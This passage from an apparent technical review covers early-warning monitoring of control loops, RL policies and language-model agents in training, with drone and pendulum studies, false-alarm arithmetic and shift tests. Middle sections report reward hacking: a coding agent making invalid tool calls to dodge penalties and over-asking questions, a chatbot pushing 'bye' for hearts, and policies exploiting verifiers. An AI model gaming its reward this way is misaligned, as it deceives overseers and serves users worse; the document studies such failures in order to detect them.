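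| 0.6 | 0.54 | 4 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.76 | 8 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | 114 | 0.56 |

The command is a fixed multiple of the deviation, so a log of commands has the same AC1.

AC1 is more sensitive to early wear than the variance is. Its standard error over n samples is about √((1 − p²)/n), or 0.057 for 300 samples from the healthy machine. When the actuator loses a fifth of its effectiveness, AC1 rises by almost four standard errors, while the variance rises by little more than one of its own. With the overcorrecting controller u = −1.9x, AC1 rises steadily from −0.70 even while moderate wear improves the reward.

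A real machine has many variables, so engineers describe its recovery with a *Jacobian*, a matrix that gives the effect of a small deviation in each variable on every variable one step later. The loop is stable if all the matrix's eigenvalues, which correspond to p, are smaller than 1 in magnitude. If the slowest deviation oscillates as it fades, AC1 approaches the cosine of the angle the oscillation covers between samples. At 500 samples per second, this cosine is 0.97 for a 20 Hz oscillation and 0.31 for a 100 Hz one.

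### A recipe for monitoring

For their pendulum and drone experiments, van Beers and colleagues set out a procedure that needs no model of the machine:

1. Choose a signal close to the controller, such as its commands or the actuator's response, because instability in the loop is likely to appear there.
2. Remove slow trends by subtracting the average of the last D samples, where D ≤ Fs/(4Fm). Fs is the sampling rate, and Fm is the frequency that separates ordinary control from the faster behaviour of interest.
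3. Calculate AC1 over a sliding window of W samples, where W ≥ 8D.
4. Compare the result with readings from the same machine when it was healthy.

For the pendulum, Fs was 100 Hz and Fm was 6.25 Hz, which gives D = 4 and W = 32, or about a third of a second. A longer window detects a lasting change better, and a shorter one can catch a brief loss of stability.

The healthy reference is essential because no single AC1 value indicates danger in every system. A deviation that halves every tenth of a second has an AC1 of 0.5 at ten samples per second and 0.93 at a hundred. Removing trends also changes the range of AC1 values. In the last column of the table above, AC1 approaches only 0.57 as the loop becomes unstable, so an alarm set at 0.9 would never trigger. Subtracting a short average can also hide an instability that develops slowly, although a longer AC1 window may help.

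### The pendulum

The pendulum's controller used *model predictive control*, which uses a model of the machine to plan a short way ahead, carries out the first planned action and then plans again. Van Beers and colleagues ran 100 noisy simulations at each setting of the tipping torque and calculated AC1 from the actuator's force.

| Tipping torque (normal = 1) | Average angle error (radians) | Median AC1 | Runs that ended in a fall |
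|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0029 | 0.73 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.0024 | 0.74 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.0028 | 0.79 | 0% |
| 2.5 | 0.0103 | 0.83 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.544 | not reported | 98% |

The angle error was slightly lower at double the normal torque than at half the normal torque, so ranking by error alone would have put these two settings in the wrong order. AC1 gave the correct order for all four stable settings.

However, the differences in AC1 were small. The standard-error formula gives a single 32-sample reading a standard error of about 0.12, more than twice the rise from 0.74 to 0.79. That rise would reach two standard errors with roughly 700 samples, or seven seconds of data.

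The starting position also affected AC1. The normal pendulum's median AC1 was 0.74 when the cart started 0.1 metres from its target, but 0.71 in a second experiment where it started on target. This difference is more than half the effect of doubling the torque, so a healthy reference should come from operating conditions similar to those being monitored.

The second experiment made the cart lighter, which forced the controller to react faster than its hardware allowed. As the mass decreased from 3 kg to 0.2 kg, AC1 rose from 0.70 to 0.79. At 0.1 kg, the pendulum fell in every run with sensor noise but stayed upright without noise.

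### Damaged propellers on real drones

van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for loss of control in complex systems*, analysed 247 flights of about a minute each by an autonomous drone. It flew 50 times undamaged, 105 times with 10% damage to one propeller's blades and 92 times with 15%. It hovered, circled, or flew between the corners of an imaginary box, sometimes in the wind from a large fan. The researchers used rotor speeds sampled at 500 Hz, with D = 3 and W = 300. They had chosen that window by trial, before they published the recipe, so that healthy readings would centre near 0.5.

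At 10% damage, the flight path hardly changed, but AC1 tended to rise. The researchers took each rotor's median AC1 over a flight, so three of the four values from each damaged flight came from undamaged rotors. They then estimated the probability that a random value from the damaged flights was higher than one from the healthy flights, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.59 at 10% damage (95% interval 0.54 to 0.63) and 0.76 at 15% damage (0.72 to 0.80).

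The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat a flight's four values as independent, although all four rotors share a controller and the same wind. Still, van Beers and colleagues reported in their December 2025 preprint that the increases remained largely significant when they varied W from 50 to 1,500 samples, though the evidence weakened with longer windows. A second drone, with a different controller, also showed rising AC1 in 120 hovering flights with up to 55% damage.

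### How much one alarm reveals

A single reading can be hard to interpret even when groups of flights differ clearly. The table converts the two probabilities into alarm performance, assuming that healthy and damaged readings are normally distributed with the same spread. The alarm threshold is the level that 5% of healthy readings exceed.

| | 10% damage | 15% damage |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the averages, in standard deviations | 0.32 | 1.00 |
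| Overlap of the two distributions | 87% | 62% |
| Damaged readings that trigger the alarm | 9% | 26% |
| Independent readings to average for an even chance of detection | 26 | 3 |

Suppose one drone in ten has 10% damage and the rest are healthy. Only about one alarm in six would then come from a damaged drone. If the damage were 15% instead, a little over one alarm in three would. A single alarm is therefore a reason to take more readings, and a persistent rise over many flights is much better evidence.

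A monitor designed for one drone might do better than these figures suggest. Most of the rise in AC1 came from the damaged rotor, so comparing each rotor with its own healthy record should separate damaged from healthy readings more clearly. The damaged readings were also more spread out, which would put more of them above a high threshold. The 247 flights exclude those that crashed, which may have had some of the highest AC1 values.

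The probability also depended on which rotors were damaged. At 15% damage, it was 0.83 for the rear rotors and 0.70 for the front ones. The researchers think the rear rotors work harder because the battery sits at the back. At 10% damage to the front rotors, the probability was 0.54, which is consistent with no effect.

Wind can produce a similar rise in AC1. In windy flights, the researchers found it hard to tell whether a moderate rise came from 10% damage or from the wind, though 15% damage remained visible. The scalar example suggests why, since AC1 becomes (p + c)/(1 + pc) when each disturbance has a correlation c with the one before it. A healthy machine with p = 0.10 in gusts with c = 0.23 has an AC1 of 0.32, the same as a machine whose actuator has lost a fifth of its effectiveness.

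### Can a calm test reveal a problem?

An operator would prefer to detect a problem while the drone hovers, before it attempts a demanding manoeuvre. This worked in the simulations by van Beers and colleagues, where AC1 rose with damage even in hover.

Damage was harder to detect on the real drone. In five hovering flights at each damage level, AC1 was clearly higher after one rotor lost 21.5% of its thrust, but a loss of about 14.5% looked the same as no damage. The smaller loss did raise AC1 when the drone flew a figure-eight. A test that only has the factory robot stand still for a few seconds could therefore miss early wear, so the test routine should include some harder movements.

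AC1 reflects recovery only from the disturbances that actually occur, so it can miss a loss of stability against larger ones. In the toy robot from the discussion of closed loops, wear that halves the tipping point does not slow recovery from small leans, so AC1 in calm operation stays at 0.5. Similarly, a robot that has lost the reserve torque it needs to recover from a stumble may show no slowing until something pushes it hard.

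### Forecasts within a second of a crash

In *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors*, van Beers, Solanki and colleagues (July 2026) used AC1 to forecast an imminent loss of control. They had data on 91 such events from four drones. In 83 of these, the drone spun very fast, and the delay in its motors caused growing oscillations in roll and pitch. The other eight were *flyaways*, in which the drone climbs out of control.

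The detector compares recent AC1 readings with two distributions, one for healthy flight and one for loss of control. It runs three copies of this comparison over different windows, for example the last 150, 500 and 750 samples. As control deteriorates, the most recent readings become abnormal first, so the copy with the shortest window usually raises an alarm first. If the 500-sample copy raises an alarm, the detector predicts that the 750-sample copy will follow within 250 samples, or half a second. It shortens this forecast if the earlier alarms came closer together than expected.

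The detector caught 90 of the 91 events and raised false alarms in 5 of the 31 flights without a loss of control. On the smallest drone, it gave an average of 0.44 seconds' warning, which is too short for a person to respond but long enough for a controller that updates 4,000 times a second. On the same 49 events, each competing neural network raised at least six early false alarms, while the AC1 detector raised one.

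The detector can also work without crash data. For one drone, the researchers replaced the real loss-of-control readings with an assumed range of 0.9 to 1. The detector still caught all 34 events, though slightly later.

The detector's settings came from a parameter sweep on the two drones in the spin tests, so the two drones with flyaways are a better test of how well it generalises. The alarm threshold stayed the same, and the windows were adjusted for one drone's different filters. The detector caught all eight flyaways, but on one drone its timing was off by an average of 3.1 seconds. It also raised an alarm on that drone's only flight without a flyaway, though calling this a false alarm may be too harsh, because it came during rotor oscillations of a kind that had often led to flyaways.

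### When slowing comes too late or never appears

AC1 does not rise before a sudden failure such as a snapped propeller, because the control loop's recovery does not slow down first. Van Beers and colleagues exclude sudden faults and collisions from their claims.

The warning can also come too late if conditions change quickly. Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, measured recovery directly by disturbing a laser with microsecond pulses. When they held its power supply steady, its response lasted longest, on average, at the threshold where the laser switches on. When they raised the power continuously, the slowest recovery came after the threshold. Their theory predicted that it would come 1.6% past the threshold for the slowest increase and 6.4% past it for one four times as fast, although the measurements only partly agreed.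 Motor wear over months should be slow enough to avoid this problem, but overheating within minutes may not be.

*In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) notes that a rapid change in conditions or a large random disturbance can push a system past a tipping point with little or no slowing beforehand. The paper's trained predictor gave earlier and more accurate warnings than AC1 and other classical signals in 13 of 14 test systems.

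AC1 can even fall as a system approaches a critical point. *Early warning signals for critical transitions in a thermoacoustic system* describes an experiment with interacting heat and sound in which AC1 decreased towards the critical point under natural background noise, although the variance still provided a warning. When a loudspeaker added noise, AC1 rose as expected. The paper attributes the inconsistency to relying on a single recording. Monitoring the variance alongside AC1 is a precaution that takes little extra effort.

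Even a genuine rise in AC1 does not show how close the machine is to failure. The pendulum had a median AC1 of 0.79 both with double the tipping torque and with a 0.2 kg cart. None of the runs with double torque ended in a fall, but 1% of those with the light cart did, and the light cart's angle error was more than six times as large. Because both changes produced the same AC1, an operator also cannot identify the cause from that value. If the machine was already close to instability when the operator recorded the healthy reference, it may fail before AC1 rises noticeably.

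### Does the method work for learned policies?

These pendulum and drone experiments all used controllers designed by engineers. No published experiment appears to have tracked AC1 in a frozen RL policy as its hardware deteriorated.

The theory should carry over most easily when the policy holds a machine near one steady state. *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers* (2026) measured the recovery of learned controllers that rotate an object to a target orientation. The largest eigenvalue magnitude among the loops it evaluated was 0.873, so even the small deviations that decay most slowly shrink to a tenth of their size in about 17 steps. But the calculation requires a model of the machine, and the researchers first had to correct the policies so that they would stay at the target.

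*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) tested whether two almost identical starting states lead to the same motion. In simple tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, the motions converged under policies trained with SAC and TD3, two standard RL methods. In simulated walking and running, they moved apart exponentially, though within limits, even when the policy earned a high reward. In one example, changing the torso's angle by 0.0005 degrees produced a visibly different walk after 50 steps.

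A healthy walking policy may keep its balance after a disturbance but never return to the exact motion it was following. Lag-1 autocorrelation (AC1) might still change when a motor wears, but a rise would no longer be clearly connected to the stability margin. Gait rhythm would also affect AC1, so a change in walking speed could look like a change in stability.

Monitors for learned policies usually rely on signals other than slow recovery. *Continue, Abort, or Fall* (2026) trains a network to predict falls in humanoid acrobatics. In 13 trials, the network correctly identified all five failures, on average 0.544 seconds ahead, with no false alarms. *ActProbe* (2026) looks for disagreement between a robot's successive plans and for unusually large commands.

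The nearest test of AC1 on learned policies used a closely related measure to choose between them. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) tested whether policies with more regular commands keep more of their reward when actuators become slow or noisy. One of its measures, the average squared change between successive commands divided by twice the variance of the commands, is approximately 1 − AC1. Policies selected by the paper's preferred measure of regularity earned about as much as one fixed policy, which scored 4.310. Picking at random from the eligible policies scored 4.286, so there was little to gain from any selection rule.

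In that test, regular commands, and so a high AC1, were a possible sign of robustness, whereas in the drone studies a rise in AC1 is a warning. These readings are compatible because the test compared different policies, while the drone studies followed a single loop over time. An operator should therefore compare a policy's AC1 with its own healthy record, not with another policy's AC1.

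## Warning signs while an agent is still learning

If the factory robot's policy were still learning, a change in its data would no longer indicate a fault, because each update can change which states the policy visits even when the environment stays the same.

Much of the evidence about learning agents comes from language models. In *post-training*, developers take a model that can already produce text and use RL to make it better at particular tasks, such as answering questions with a search engine. Some companies continue this training after release, using feedback from users. Behdin and colleagues argue that deployed agents should keep learning, because ignoring the live reward means forgoing better performance indefinitely.

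Monitoring an agent that is still learning requires a baseline for something that is supposed to change. For example, the entropy of a language model's word choices usually falls as the model becomes more confident. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run that failed as its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps (updates of the model's parameters). Entropy also fell in the most stable run in the same series, from about 0.73 to 0.64.

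*Long-MDR* (2026) counts a fall in entropy as a collapse only if it is sustained and the reward has stopped rising. Waiting for the reward to level off reduces false alarms but gives less advance warning. Entropy can also rise. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) found bursts of rising entropy on three agent tasks, often after the reward had levelled off.

### Fifteen training steps of warning

Verma's book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, proposes an earlier signal, the number of turns an agent takes per episode. Its search agent is a four-billion-parameter model that answers questions by searching Wikipedia, and each search-and-read step is a *turn*. The reward combined five components, including answer accuracy and the cost of searching. In four runs, Verma normalised each component separately before combining them, and none of the runs beat the earlier method. The number of turns per episode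 became erratic about fifteen training steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests an alarm at about 1.5 times the baseline, so an agent that normally takes four turns would trigger it at six.

Verma calls the threshold a rule of thumb calibrated on these runs, which all used the same model, task and unsuccessful training method. Two of the runs learned nothing, and one of those stopped when it ran out of memory. These two had little reward to lose, so the pattern may rest on fewer than four real collapses. The book also gives no false alarm rate for healthy runs, in which an agent might take more turns because it is learning to search thoroughly.

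In other failures, the number of turns falls. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a coding agent whose training reward dropped from 0.351 to 0.050 over 29 training steps, while its turns per episode fell from 18.9 to about one. An alarm set at 1.5 times the baseline would have stayed silent. *EvoTrainer* (2026) traces a similar collapse to the reward formula, which multiplied the score by

1 − 0.3 × (turns taken / turns allowed)

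This factor could lower the score by at most 30%, yet two versions of the agent trained with it ended up taking about one turn per task. A version trained without it kept working for hundreds of training steps. A monitor of turn counts should therefore react to both increases and decreases.

### The spread of rewards

Many of these agents train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. If every attempt gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group.

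The spread of rewards can shrink before their average falls. In one task in *RAGEN* (2025), the standard deviation dropped sharply at training step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In another, both fell near step 10, so the drop in spread gave no early warning. The spread also shrinks as an agent comes to succeed almost every time. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the standard deviation is 0.50 at a success rate of 50% and 0.22 at 95%.

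Dividing by the standard deviation can also give a tiny reward a large influence. Suppose four attempts all fail, but a small bonus gives them rewards of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. After GRPO's normalisation, these become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and they would be the same if the bonus were ten times larger or smaller. Everything the model learns from that group therefore comes from the bonus, even though the bonus barely affects the average reward.

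In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) studied this effect in agents that received a small bonus for predicting their next observation. A success on the simulated household tasks was worth 10, while the bonus could change an episode's return by at most 0.1. Runs that kept the bonus and the usual normalisation ended with nearly perfect predictions and almost no successes. Removing only the normalisation's division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the level of agents without the bonus.

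Wang's early-warning rule has better support than the turn-count threshold because Wang tested it on held-out runs. It detected all three collapses, 13 to 73 training steps ahead, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs. With so few healthy runs, one false alarm is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from under 1% to about 40%.

### How tool outputs disappear into an average

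An agent that uses tools also reads text it didn't write, such as search results and error messages. Microsoft's *Diagnosing instability in production-scale agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes how this can destabilise training while the average reward, entropy and divergence from a reference policy look normal. The reference policy is a version of the model against which training compares the current one. If α is the share of training states that follow a tool call, the distribution of states is

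d(s) = (1 − α) × d_text(s) + α × d_tool(s)

During training, α grows and more of the data comes from situations that were rare for the reference policy. In those situations, the reference policy often assigns a low probability to what the current policy writes.

Those low probabilities matter because the training method uses the ratio of the current policy's probability to the reference policy's. If an update raises the probability of one *token*, a word or part of a word, from 0.5 to 0.51, the ratio is 1.02. The same increase of 0.01 from a probability of 0.001 gives a ratio of 11. When the reference policy generates the samples and the probabilities of the other tokens shrink in proportion, the variance of the ratio is 0.0004 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, which is 250 times as large. The average ratio can't be used to detect this difference because it is exactly 1 in both cases.

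An overall average can hide the problem, as this invented example with two groups of tokens shows. The table gives the average absolute value of the log ratio.

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tool call | 95% | 0.040 | 0.030 |
| After a tool call | 5% | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| All tokens | 100% | 0.040 | 0.0385 |

The figure for tokens after a tool call has grown fivefold, but the overall average has fallen slightly. If these tokens later make up 20% of the total, the average will jump to 0.064 even if the figure for each group stays the same. By then, the instability will have been present for some time.

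Microsoft recommends tracking the two groups separately and using the 95th percentile instead of the average. In its experiments, this percentile rose steadily after tool calls and stayed level or fell elsewhere. Restricting what the tools could return suppressed the rise, which supports the proposed cause. But the experiments were small and short, and Microsoft does not give a lead time or a false alarm rate.

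*SimpleTIR* (2025) independently supports part of the mechanism. It found very improbable tokens in a code interpreter's output, then in the model's own text in the second and third turns, and finally a nonsensical response in the fourth. In multi-turn training, gradients spiked repeatedly and performance collapsed, while single-turn training went smoothly.

### A score that holds while quality falls

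The reward may also be wrong. It often comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained to predict human judgements, or from a check that covers only part of the task, and both are only proxies for quality. Either can become inaccurate when its inputs change to a kind it wasn't built to score. A policy can also *exploit* scoring errors, because training reinforces any behaviour that scores too highly.

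In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), one reward model identified the better of two answers 97.9% of the time on familiar material but only 56.3% in a new domain, where guessing would achieve 50%. No policy was training against the reward model, so exploitation can't explain the drop. The typical gap between its scores for the two answers also shrank, from 1.72 to 0.25 standard deviations. An operator could notice the smaller gap without knowing which answer was better.

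Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, measured how a model exploited a proxy reward. The model had to explain why a program allowed or blocked a request by naming the features of the request that mattered. The researchers could calculate these features exactly. The proxy rewarded any list of features that was enough to determine the decision and didn't penalise irrelevant ones. After 150 training steps, the proxy reward was 0.940, but the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. A model trained on the true score reached 0.871 on average.

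The length of the lists gave an early sign, growing from 6.0 to 7.5 features. Within the first third of training, it moved outside the range seen in runs with other kinds of scorer. In ten further runs with different software and settings, the proxy always did worse than the exact score, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22.

An outdated scorer doesn't always do harm. When Arunkumar and colleagues deleted one of the program's rules from the scorer, its scores were far below the true ones, but models trained on them did about as well as models trained on the exact score. The scorer still ranked most answers correctly, and GRPO-style training depends mainly on rankings.

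During training, a policy can learn to exploit a reward model that was fitted to an earlier policy's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers fit the reward model to the first policy's answers, while later policies produce different ones. Suppose an answer of length x has true quality 2x − x², which peaks at x = 1, and the first policy's lengths are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. If the reward model is the best straight line through that data, its score is about 0.04 + 1.5x. Score and quality both rise with length until x = 1, but beyond that the score keeps rising while quality falls. At x = 2 the score is about 3.04 and the quality is zero.

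Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, used two checks to find out whether the scorer or the policy had changed. They trained an image generator on scores from its own ability to interpret images, then tested the scorer on a fixed set of good and bad images and on the generator's latest output. With a frozen scorer, AUROC on the fixed set stayed at 0.812, but the scorer's correlation with a panel of outside scorers on new images fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator changed. When the scorer shared parameters with the generator, AUROC on the fixed set also fell, to 0.630. A fixed test set can therefore reveal damage to the scorer, but detecting that the policy has moved beyond what the scorer judges well requires fresh samples with independent scores.

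Some scorers do stay accurate as the policy changes. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below true accuracy for all 100 training steps. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found no significant trend over 310 steps in how well a frozen scorer ranked correct answers above wrong ones. Performance still declined later in every run that used the scorer's continuous score, as the policy exploited a remaining bias related to length. Both studies could check scores against answer keys, which few deployed agents have.

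### Agents trained on their users' reactions

Companies have reported similar problems in products. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot partly on a prediction of whether a user would react to a message with a heart. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the most strongly trained version received 28% more hearts, but its score from a separate helpfulness model fell by 16%, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Predicted and actual hearts rose together, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

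*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at Meta in which the warning was available before release. The team repeatedly updated a social chat model and used a reward model to compare each version with the previous one. On prompts from users, version 12 won 70.7% of comparisons, above the usual 50% to 65%, but on prompts from internal testers it won only 43.7%. In a week-long trial with users, the depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts, as a warning. The 65% threshold is based largely on one bad release, and engagement is only a proxy for what users gain from the product.

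Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding agent from live feedback as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reports that the training process originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. The agent learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the bad reward.

A loophole like this can raise the average logged reward while the agent completes fewer tasks. Suppose success scores 1 and failure −1, and the agent succeeds on 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each. The average reward is 0.2. If the agent makes a broken call on every hard task, those tasks are missing from the log and the average rises to 0.8, while the share of all tasks completed falls from 60% to 45%. Cursor closed the loophole by counting broken calls as failures.

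The agent later began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with when training on real users than in a simulator. But both loopholes kept bad outcomes out of the reward, so training alone couldn't correct them even when users were dissatisfied. The team discovered the excessive questions by monitoring how often the agent edited code, and then changed the reward.

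## From alarm to action

An alarm is useful only if its lead time is longer than the time needed to respond. Responding includes confirming the alarm, choosing an action, carrying it out and waiting for it to take effect.

Van Beers and colleagues forecast some losses of control in drones up to 0.9 seconds ahead. That gives a flight controller ample time to respond, but a pilot may barely have begun to react. Their monitor only warns the controller, so the drone also needs software that can correct the problem.

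A cooling plant allows much more time. Suppose a plant holds 20 tonnes of chilled water and removes 500 kilowatts of heat. If wear cuts its capacity by a fifth, the water warms by one degree every 14 minutes. If the equipment tolerates a rise of five degrees, the operator has 70 minutes, which is enough for a technician on site to act. If the cooling stops altogether, the water warms by those five degrees in 14 minutes.

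How early an alarm must come depends on the response it triggers. Suppose an agent in a communications network divides radio capacity among several services once a second. A simple rule can replace the agent at the next decision, but retraining the agent may take hours. An alarm five minutes before customers notice a problem is early enough to switch to the rule but much too late to retrain.

### False alarms across a fleet

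Suppose a company checks 500 machines every minute and raises an alarm when a reading is more than three standard deviations from its healthy average. If readings are independent and normally distributed, a reading from a healthy machine crosses this threshold with probability 0.0027. The company takes 720,000 readings a day, so it gets about 1,900 false alarms daily.

One machine raises a false alarm every 1/0.0027 = 370 checks on average, or about every six hours. The fleet averages one every 44 seconds. A threshold of about 4.8 standard deviations would reduce this to one a day. But real readings may not follow the normal curve that far from the average, and a full day of healthy data from the fleet would contain only about one reading that extreme, so checking the threshold would take weeks of data.

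A *persistence rule* raises an alarm only after several abnormal readings in a row. If readings are independent, requiring two reduces false alarms to about five a day, and requiring three reduces them to one every 70 days. But readings a minute apart are usually similar. If half of all abnormal readings are immediately followed by another, the three-reading rule still raises about 240 false alarms a day. Persistence also delays real alarms. If a fault moves the average reading to the threshold, half the readings cross it. It then takes two checks on average to get one abnormal reading, but fourteen to get three in a row.

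Monitoring more channels creates more chances for a false alarm. Four independent channels, each with a threshold of three standard deviations, would produce about 7,700 false alarms a day. Dividing each channel's permitted false-alarm probability by four restores the single-channel rate and raises each threshold to 3.4 standard deviations. This is stricter than necessary when the channels are correlated. BFAR avoids that problem by resampling whole healthy runs. Van Beers and colleagues instead average the outputs of several detectors, which reduces the influence of one erratic detector but can also weaken the signal of a fault that appears in only one channel.

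After maintenance, the healthy record may no longer fit the machine, since a new motor can look as abnormal as a worn one. A new baseline needs enough data, because with 30 independent readings the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 13%, and if it is 13% too low, false alarms more than triple. The operator should also test the repaired machine before recording the baseline, or the monitor will treat any fault the repair missed as normal.

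### When faults are rare

Suppose each of the 500 machines develops a fault once every ten years, so there are 50 faults a year, and the monitor detects 45 of them. The table shows how many of the monitor's alarms are genuine.

| Average time between false alarms on one machine | False alarms a year in the fleet | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 370 minutes | 710,000 | 0.006% |
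| 1 week | 26,000 | 0.2% |
| 1 year | 500 | 8% |
| 10 years | 50 | 47% |

For half the alarms to be genuine, false alarms must be as rare as detected faults. The table also overstates the benefit of stricter thresholds, because in practice they would detect fewer faults or detect them later.

A follow-up test can filter out false alarms. If the test clears 95% of healthy machines and confirms 90% of faulty ones, adding it to the monitor with one false alarm per machine per year would leave 25 false alarms and about 40 genuine ones, so roughly 60% of the remaining alarms would be genuine. The test has to measure something new, because repeating the original measurement may repeat the original mistake.

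### Testing for harm

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, developed an alarm that ignores changes unless they make a model's results worse. The method was designed for models that make predictions, but it works with any loss that has fixed limits, such as 1 for a failed delivery and 0 for a successful one:

1. Choose how large an increase in the average loss is acceptable, ε.
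2. Measure the loss on healthy examples with known outcomes, and calculate an upper confidence bound U on its true average.
3. As each new outcome arrives, update a lower confidence bound L on the average loss since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm if L is greater than U + ε.

The lower bound, L, is a *confidence sequence*, so it holds at every step at once with a chosen probability. If U has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, and L has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however often the operator checks. An ordinary confidence bound lacks this property, and in a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, repeated checks soon pushed its error rate above the intended 10%. An engineer could divide the 10% among the checks, but if each check gets half the share of the one before, the twentieth has an allowed error rate of only about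 one in ten million.

Uncertainty makes the alarm harder to trigger. In one simulation with ε = 0.05, a thousand healthy examples put U about 0.025 above the measured healthy loss, so the lower bound had to exceed that loss by about 0.075 to trigger the alarm.

Visible changes are not always harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a small network that reads handwritten digits. They blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them to one side. Only the sideways move consistently caused a harmful loss of accuracy, although to a person it looks the mildest.

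A long healthy history can delay the alarm because the method averages the loss since monitoring began. Suppose a robot fails in 5% of its first 1,000 deliveries and in 25% after a fault, with ε = 0.05. Even with perfect knowledge of the failure rates, the average would not pass the 10% threshold until 334 deliveries after the fault. After 10,000 healthy deliveries, this would take 3,334 deliveries.

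One remedy is to start a new test at every step and raise an alarm when any of them does. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the guaranteed average time between false alarms is 1/δ steps. At δ = 0.05, that is only 20 steps. With one step a minute, guaranteeing an average of a week between false alarms requires a δ of about 0.0001. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) also adapts the harm test to detect a change point, with a shorter expected delay for shifts that increase the loss more.

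These methods need known outcomes, and waiting for them adds to the delay. They also assume independent examples, so for a robot each example should be a whole episode. Even then, one humid day can affect several episodes.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing outcomes with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. Their monitor counts the cases whose predicted error exceeds a cutoff, which they choose using healthy data with known outcomes. The error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the cutoffs still caught 40% to 90% of the high-error cases. The limit on false alarms holds only if a shift doesn't increase the share of all cases that the monitor flags wrongly. Heavier crates could break this assumption if the second model predicts high errors for them but the robot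 carries them safely.

A few real outcomes can correct such a predictor. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine many predicted outcomes with a few true ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

predicted loss on unlabelled cases + (true loss − predicted loss) on labelled cases

If the predicted failure rate is 8% on unlabelled cases, and the labelled cases have a predicted rate of 9% but a true rate of 12%, the corrected estimate adds the 3-point difference to 8%, giving 11%.

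They tested the method on an image classifier while gradually adding noise, with one labelled and fifteen unlabelled images per step. The true loss passed the acceptable limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800. A method that used only the unlabelled images never raised an alarm. They set the permitted chance of a false alarm at 25%, and a stricter setting would generally delay the alarm.

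Alarms of this kind go off only after the harm they measure has occurred. They also fail to detect when a motor has lost part of its stability margin but still performs normally. An operator could use an earlier, less reliable alarm to start reversible responses that take little effort, and wait for evidence of harm before starting one that takes much more, such as retraining.

### A monitor for network agents

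Ameur, Brik and Ksentini, in *Uncertainty-Aware Zero-Touch Drift Management for Trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G Networks*, combine several warning signs into one index. Their work, from the French research institute EURECOM and the University of Sharjah, concerns agents that divide a mobile network's radio capacity among three types of service. The index is

D = (K + A + I × U) / 3

K is the Mahalanobis distance of performance indicators, such as delay and throughput, from their healthy averages. A measures how much the mix of states and actions differs from the mix late in training. U is the change in the agent's *epistemic uncertainty*, an estimate of how unfamiliar its situation is. The agent's own network produces this estimate, so the monitor doesn't need extra networks. The switch I is 1 if K or A exceeds its threshold or a periodic check is due, and 0 otherwise.

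The switch saves computation but makes the index uneven. If K and A are both 0.3 and U is 0.6, the index is 0.2 between periodic checks and 0.4 during them, even though the network hasn't changed.

In a simulated network with a sudden, lasting change, the index outperformed three methods adapted from other fields. In the table, precision is the share of flagged data that came from after the change, and recall is the share of post-change data that the monitor flagged.

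| Monitor | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index | 0.906 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 0.812 | 0.762 | 0.832 |
| Prediction of the agent's actions | 0.722 | 0.792 | 0.632 |
| Reward | 0.698 | 0.568 | 0.868 |

The paper's abstract reports an accuracy improvement of up to 23.4%, but the improvement calculated from these figures is 12% over the best rival and 30% over the weakest.

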